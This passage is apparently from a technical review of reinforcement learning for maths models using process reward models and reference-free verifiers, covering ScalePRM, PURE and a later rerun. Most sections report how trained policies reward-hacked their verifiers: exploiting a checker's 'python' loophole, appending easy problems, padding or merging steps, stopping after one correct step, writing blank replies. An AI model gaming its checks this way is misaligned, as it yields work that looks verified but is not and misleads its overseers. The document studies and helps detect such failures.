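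Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose in arithmetic tasks. Training with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. So a low error rate measured before training doesn't prevent this effect if the policy can find the pattern in the checker's errors.

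Reference-free verifiers seem especially vulnerable. In one measurement from the survey, the share of wrong solutions that such a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions became stronger. If b were 0.1 throughout, the factor would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The same verifier wrongly rejected 49% of the right solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, and under 1% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of solutions, not a training run, but a verifier would also catch a smaller share of wrong solutions as a policy improved during training. In another study, a policy trained against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers merely rephrased its solutions.

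### ScalePRM's training runs

Rahman and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the verdicts of their 14-billion-parameter verifiers, which they had built from votes among a judge's checks. They first trained the policy on 113,000 worked solutions to put each step and the final answer in marked sections, so that the verifier could find them. They then trained it on 17,000 problems, for each of which it wrote 16 solutions. These problems have known answers, but only the baseline used those answers.

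The team tried four ways of turning the verdicts into rewards. In the table, k is the number of steps marked correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The last column is the average accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

| Reward | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | y for the whole solution | 41.1% |
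| Verdict and step average | 0.6y + 0.4k/n | Lowest of the four |
| Selective | As for the final verdict, but with no update for steps whose own verdict disagrees with it | 44.0% |
| Verdict and step totals | 80% from the final verdict, 20% from the verdicts on this step and later ones | 41.2% |

The selective version fixes the weakness of outcome rewards shown in the pencil solution. If the verifier rejects the answer 26 and marks steps 1 and 2 right and steps 3 and 4 wrong, training lowers the probability of steps 3 and 4 but not of the two correct multiplications. When the verifier accepts a solution, training skips any step the verifier marked wrong.

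The main comparison uses the plain final verdict. With one attempt per question, the policy averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same policy trained on known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Averaged over 16 attempts, the first two scores are 45.2% and 41.4%, so the gap isn't an accident of single attempts. The team doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

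The verifier that gave 47.4% in training writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The one that writes only verdicts has a slightly higher ProcessBench F1, but training with it gave 44.1%, no better than training with the known answers. Choosing between the two by F1 would therefore have led to the worse training result.

As a control, the team rewarded solutions by coin toss, and accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.7% on the three-benchmark average. This control matters because, according to Gupta and Joshi, another team raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen the test problems, since it can reconstruct 55% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem's text. Because random rewards produced no gain in the control,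 Rahman and colleagues' gain is unlikely to have the same cause. The results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, support this conclusion. The verifier-trained policy averaged 22.7% there over 16 attempts, compared with 15.8% for the answer-trained one.

The policy exploited the verifiers in several ways. Without rules about format, it learned to attempt the question and then append a different problem that it could already solve. The verifier assessed the appended solution and gave it the highest score, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero. The team stopped this by rewarding only solutions with exactly one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

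The policy also exploited rewards that used the step verdicts, by changing the number of steps. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the policy split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. The selective reward led to the same padding, and the verifier missed more errors in long solutions. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step. Both rewards needed penalties on the number of steps. A reward based on the final verdict gives no direct incentive to add or merge steps, and training with it stayed stable with the format rules alone.

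Agreement among the policy's own answers could not safely replace the verifier. When the team treated the most common of 16 answers as correct, training worked about as well as with known answers for about 150 steps, then collapsed because the policy had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. An outside check can make majority answers usable. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, rewarding the majority answer only if a program could verify a formal proof of it gave 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for true answers. This method requires translating the problem correctly into formal language, which is hard to guarantee for a problem nobody has solved.

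### How a verdict could beat the true answer

A perfect verifier of final answers would only equal the known-answer baseline, so a verifier that makes mistakes can beat that baseline only if it adds something else or the baseline has a handicap. The most attractive explanation is that the verifier judges the reasoning. It can refuse to reward a solution that reaches the right number through a false step, while a check of the final answer always rewards it. A comparison of two verifiers supports this explanation. The policy trained with a verifier that reasons about each step averaged 41.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with a verifier that gives only an overall verdict.

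A second possibility is that the answer checker was less accurate than it looks. Programs that compare answers often reject correct ones written in an unexpected form. Xu and colleagues, whose audit appears in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that fixing such rejections raised the trained policy's score from 51.8% to 54.5%. A gain of that size, 2.7 points, would account for most of ScalePRM's 3.5-point lead. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often their checker was wrong.

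The two rewards also differ in that only the formula for the verifier's reward includes the format rules. Those rules alone can't explain the result, since the overall-verdict verifier's reward included them too and its policy scored 33.5%, below the answer-trained policy's 38%. But a policy trained on a known-answer reward with the same rules might score higher than 43.9%.

The verifier may also pass on knowledge from larger models, since it has twice as many parameters as the policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge wrote its training labels. When all 16 solutions in a group have right answers, or all have wrong ones, checking the answers gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the verifier's verdicts can still differ. Those differences are useful if they reflect real flaws in the solutions, and are otherwise noise.

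Three more runs would settle much of this. One would add the format rules to the known-answer reward, another would replace that reward's checker with a more tolerant one, and a third would reward only solutions that have the right answer and also pass the verifier. If the third run did clearly better than the others, the verifier's checking of the steps would be the best explanation. People should also read a sample of the solutions that the verifier accepts despite a wrong answer or rejects despite a right one. Until then, the experiment supports the claim that a good reference-free verifier can train a policy about as well as known answers can, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier is better.

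### PURE

Step rewards had matched checked answers before ScalePRM. In February 2025, Cheng, Li and colleagues published results for PURE, a method that trains a policy on a PRM's scores. The PRM had learned from PRM800K's human labels, so PURE needs human annotation but no answers to the policy's practice problems.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes reward hacking, and they replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the lowest reward in the solution, and later steps get zero credit.

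Suppose the PRM gives the pencil solution rewards of 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.3. Summing the rewards from each step onward gives 0.7, −0.2, −1.0 and −0.3, so the first step gets positive credit in a failed solution. Using the minimum instead gives −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0. In training, a policy rewarded with sums learned to write safe opening steps, such as restating the problem and planning, and never solve anything. Using the minimum prevents extra steps from raising the total.

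In practice, the method multiplies each reward r_i by a weight,

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then sums as usual. With T = 0.1, the pencil solution's worst step gets 98% of the weight and the first three steps each get about −0.69.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 MATH problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.3% with checked answers alone and 49.3% with step rewards alone, the latter measured before the policy began to exploit the process reward model. With step rewards on all 8,000 problems and checked answers for 800 of them, the run stayed stable for 500 training steps and accuracy was 53.3%.

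The 53.3% is easy to overrate. Here are the results with and without AMC, an American school competition used as one of the five benchmarks. The team's *Logs of PURE* has the figures for other numbers of checked answers.

| Reward | All five | AMC | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Step rewards only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Step rewards, 80 checked answers | 48.3 | 65.0 | 44.1 |
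| Step rewards, 800 checked answers | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |
| Step rewards, 8,000 checked answers | 50.9 | 72.5 | 45.6 |

Nearly the whole advantage comes from AMC. The AMC scores are consistent with a 40-question test, on which the best policy would have solved 33 questions and the others between 24 and 29. On the remaining four benchmarks, all five policies are within two points of each other. The results show that step rewards can match checked answers, but not that a tenth is the right share to check. The stability of the longer run is a better argument for including some checked answers. The case against summing rewards also needs qualifying, because the logs show that summing led to collapse without enough checked answers but gave 51.2% with 8,000 of them.

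Gadetsky and colleagues reran PURE's setup in 2026 using both uPRM and their PRM trained on human labels, with three random seeds per condition. The table gives averages over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, calculated from their results. "Mixed" means that a tenth of the problems also had checked answers.

| Policy | Checked answers | Human-label PRM | Human-label PRM, mixed | uPRM | uPRM, mixed |
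|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed | 47.2 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed | Collapsed | 54.3 | 54.1 |

Step rewards again did at least as well as checked answers in most of the runs that didn't fail, but the mixture no longer helped reliably. It made no difference with uPRM, and every policy still eventually learned to exploit the human-label PRM. Several scores in the table, including those of Qwen2.5-7B with uPRM, come from the last version of the policy saved before it began exploiting its PRM.

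The policies exploited the two PRMs differently. With the human-label PRM, they ended up writing blank or meaningless replies. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned after about 100 updates to write one correct opening step and stop, which earned a reward of up to 0.99. When the team trained another PRM on uPRM's labels by ordinary supervised learning, the blank replies disappeared and the policy wrote entire solutions as one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than how the PRM learned from them. Rewarding only correct steps lets a policy score well by stopping early, since a correct but unfinished solution contains no mistakes. Requiring a final answer, as ScalePRM's format rules do, should prevent this.

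The rerun used no policy larger than PURE's, which has 7 billion parameters. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few policies exceed 32 billion parameters. How a much stronger policy would behave when trained with these verifiers is largely untested.

A developer can notice the crude failures without any answers. When the policies in the rerun began to exploit a PRM, the reward jumped, the solutions became much shorter, and the policy's word probabilities moved sharply away from their starting values. A policy that slowly learns to write persuasive but wrong mathematics would show none of these signs. To catch that, the developer needs a held-out set of problems with known answers, about as hard as the unsolved ones. Training has to stop when accuracy on the held-out set falls while the verifier's reward keeps rising.
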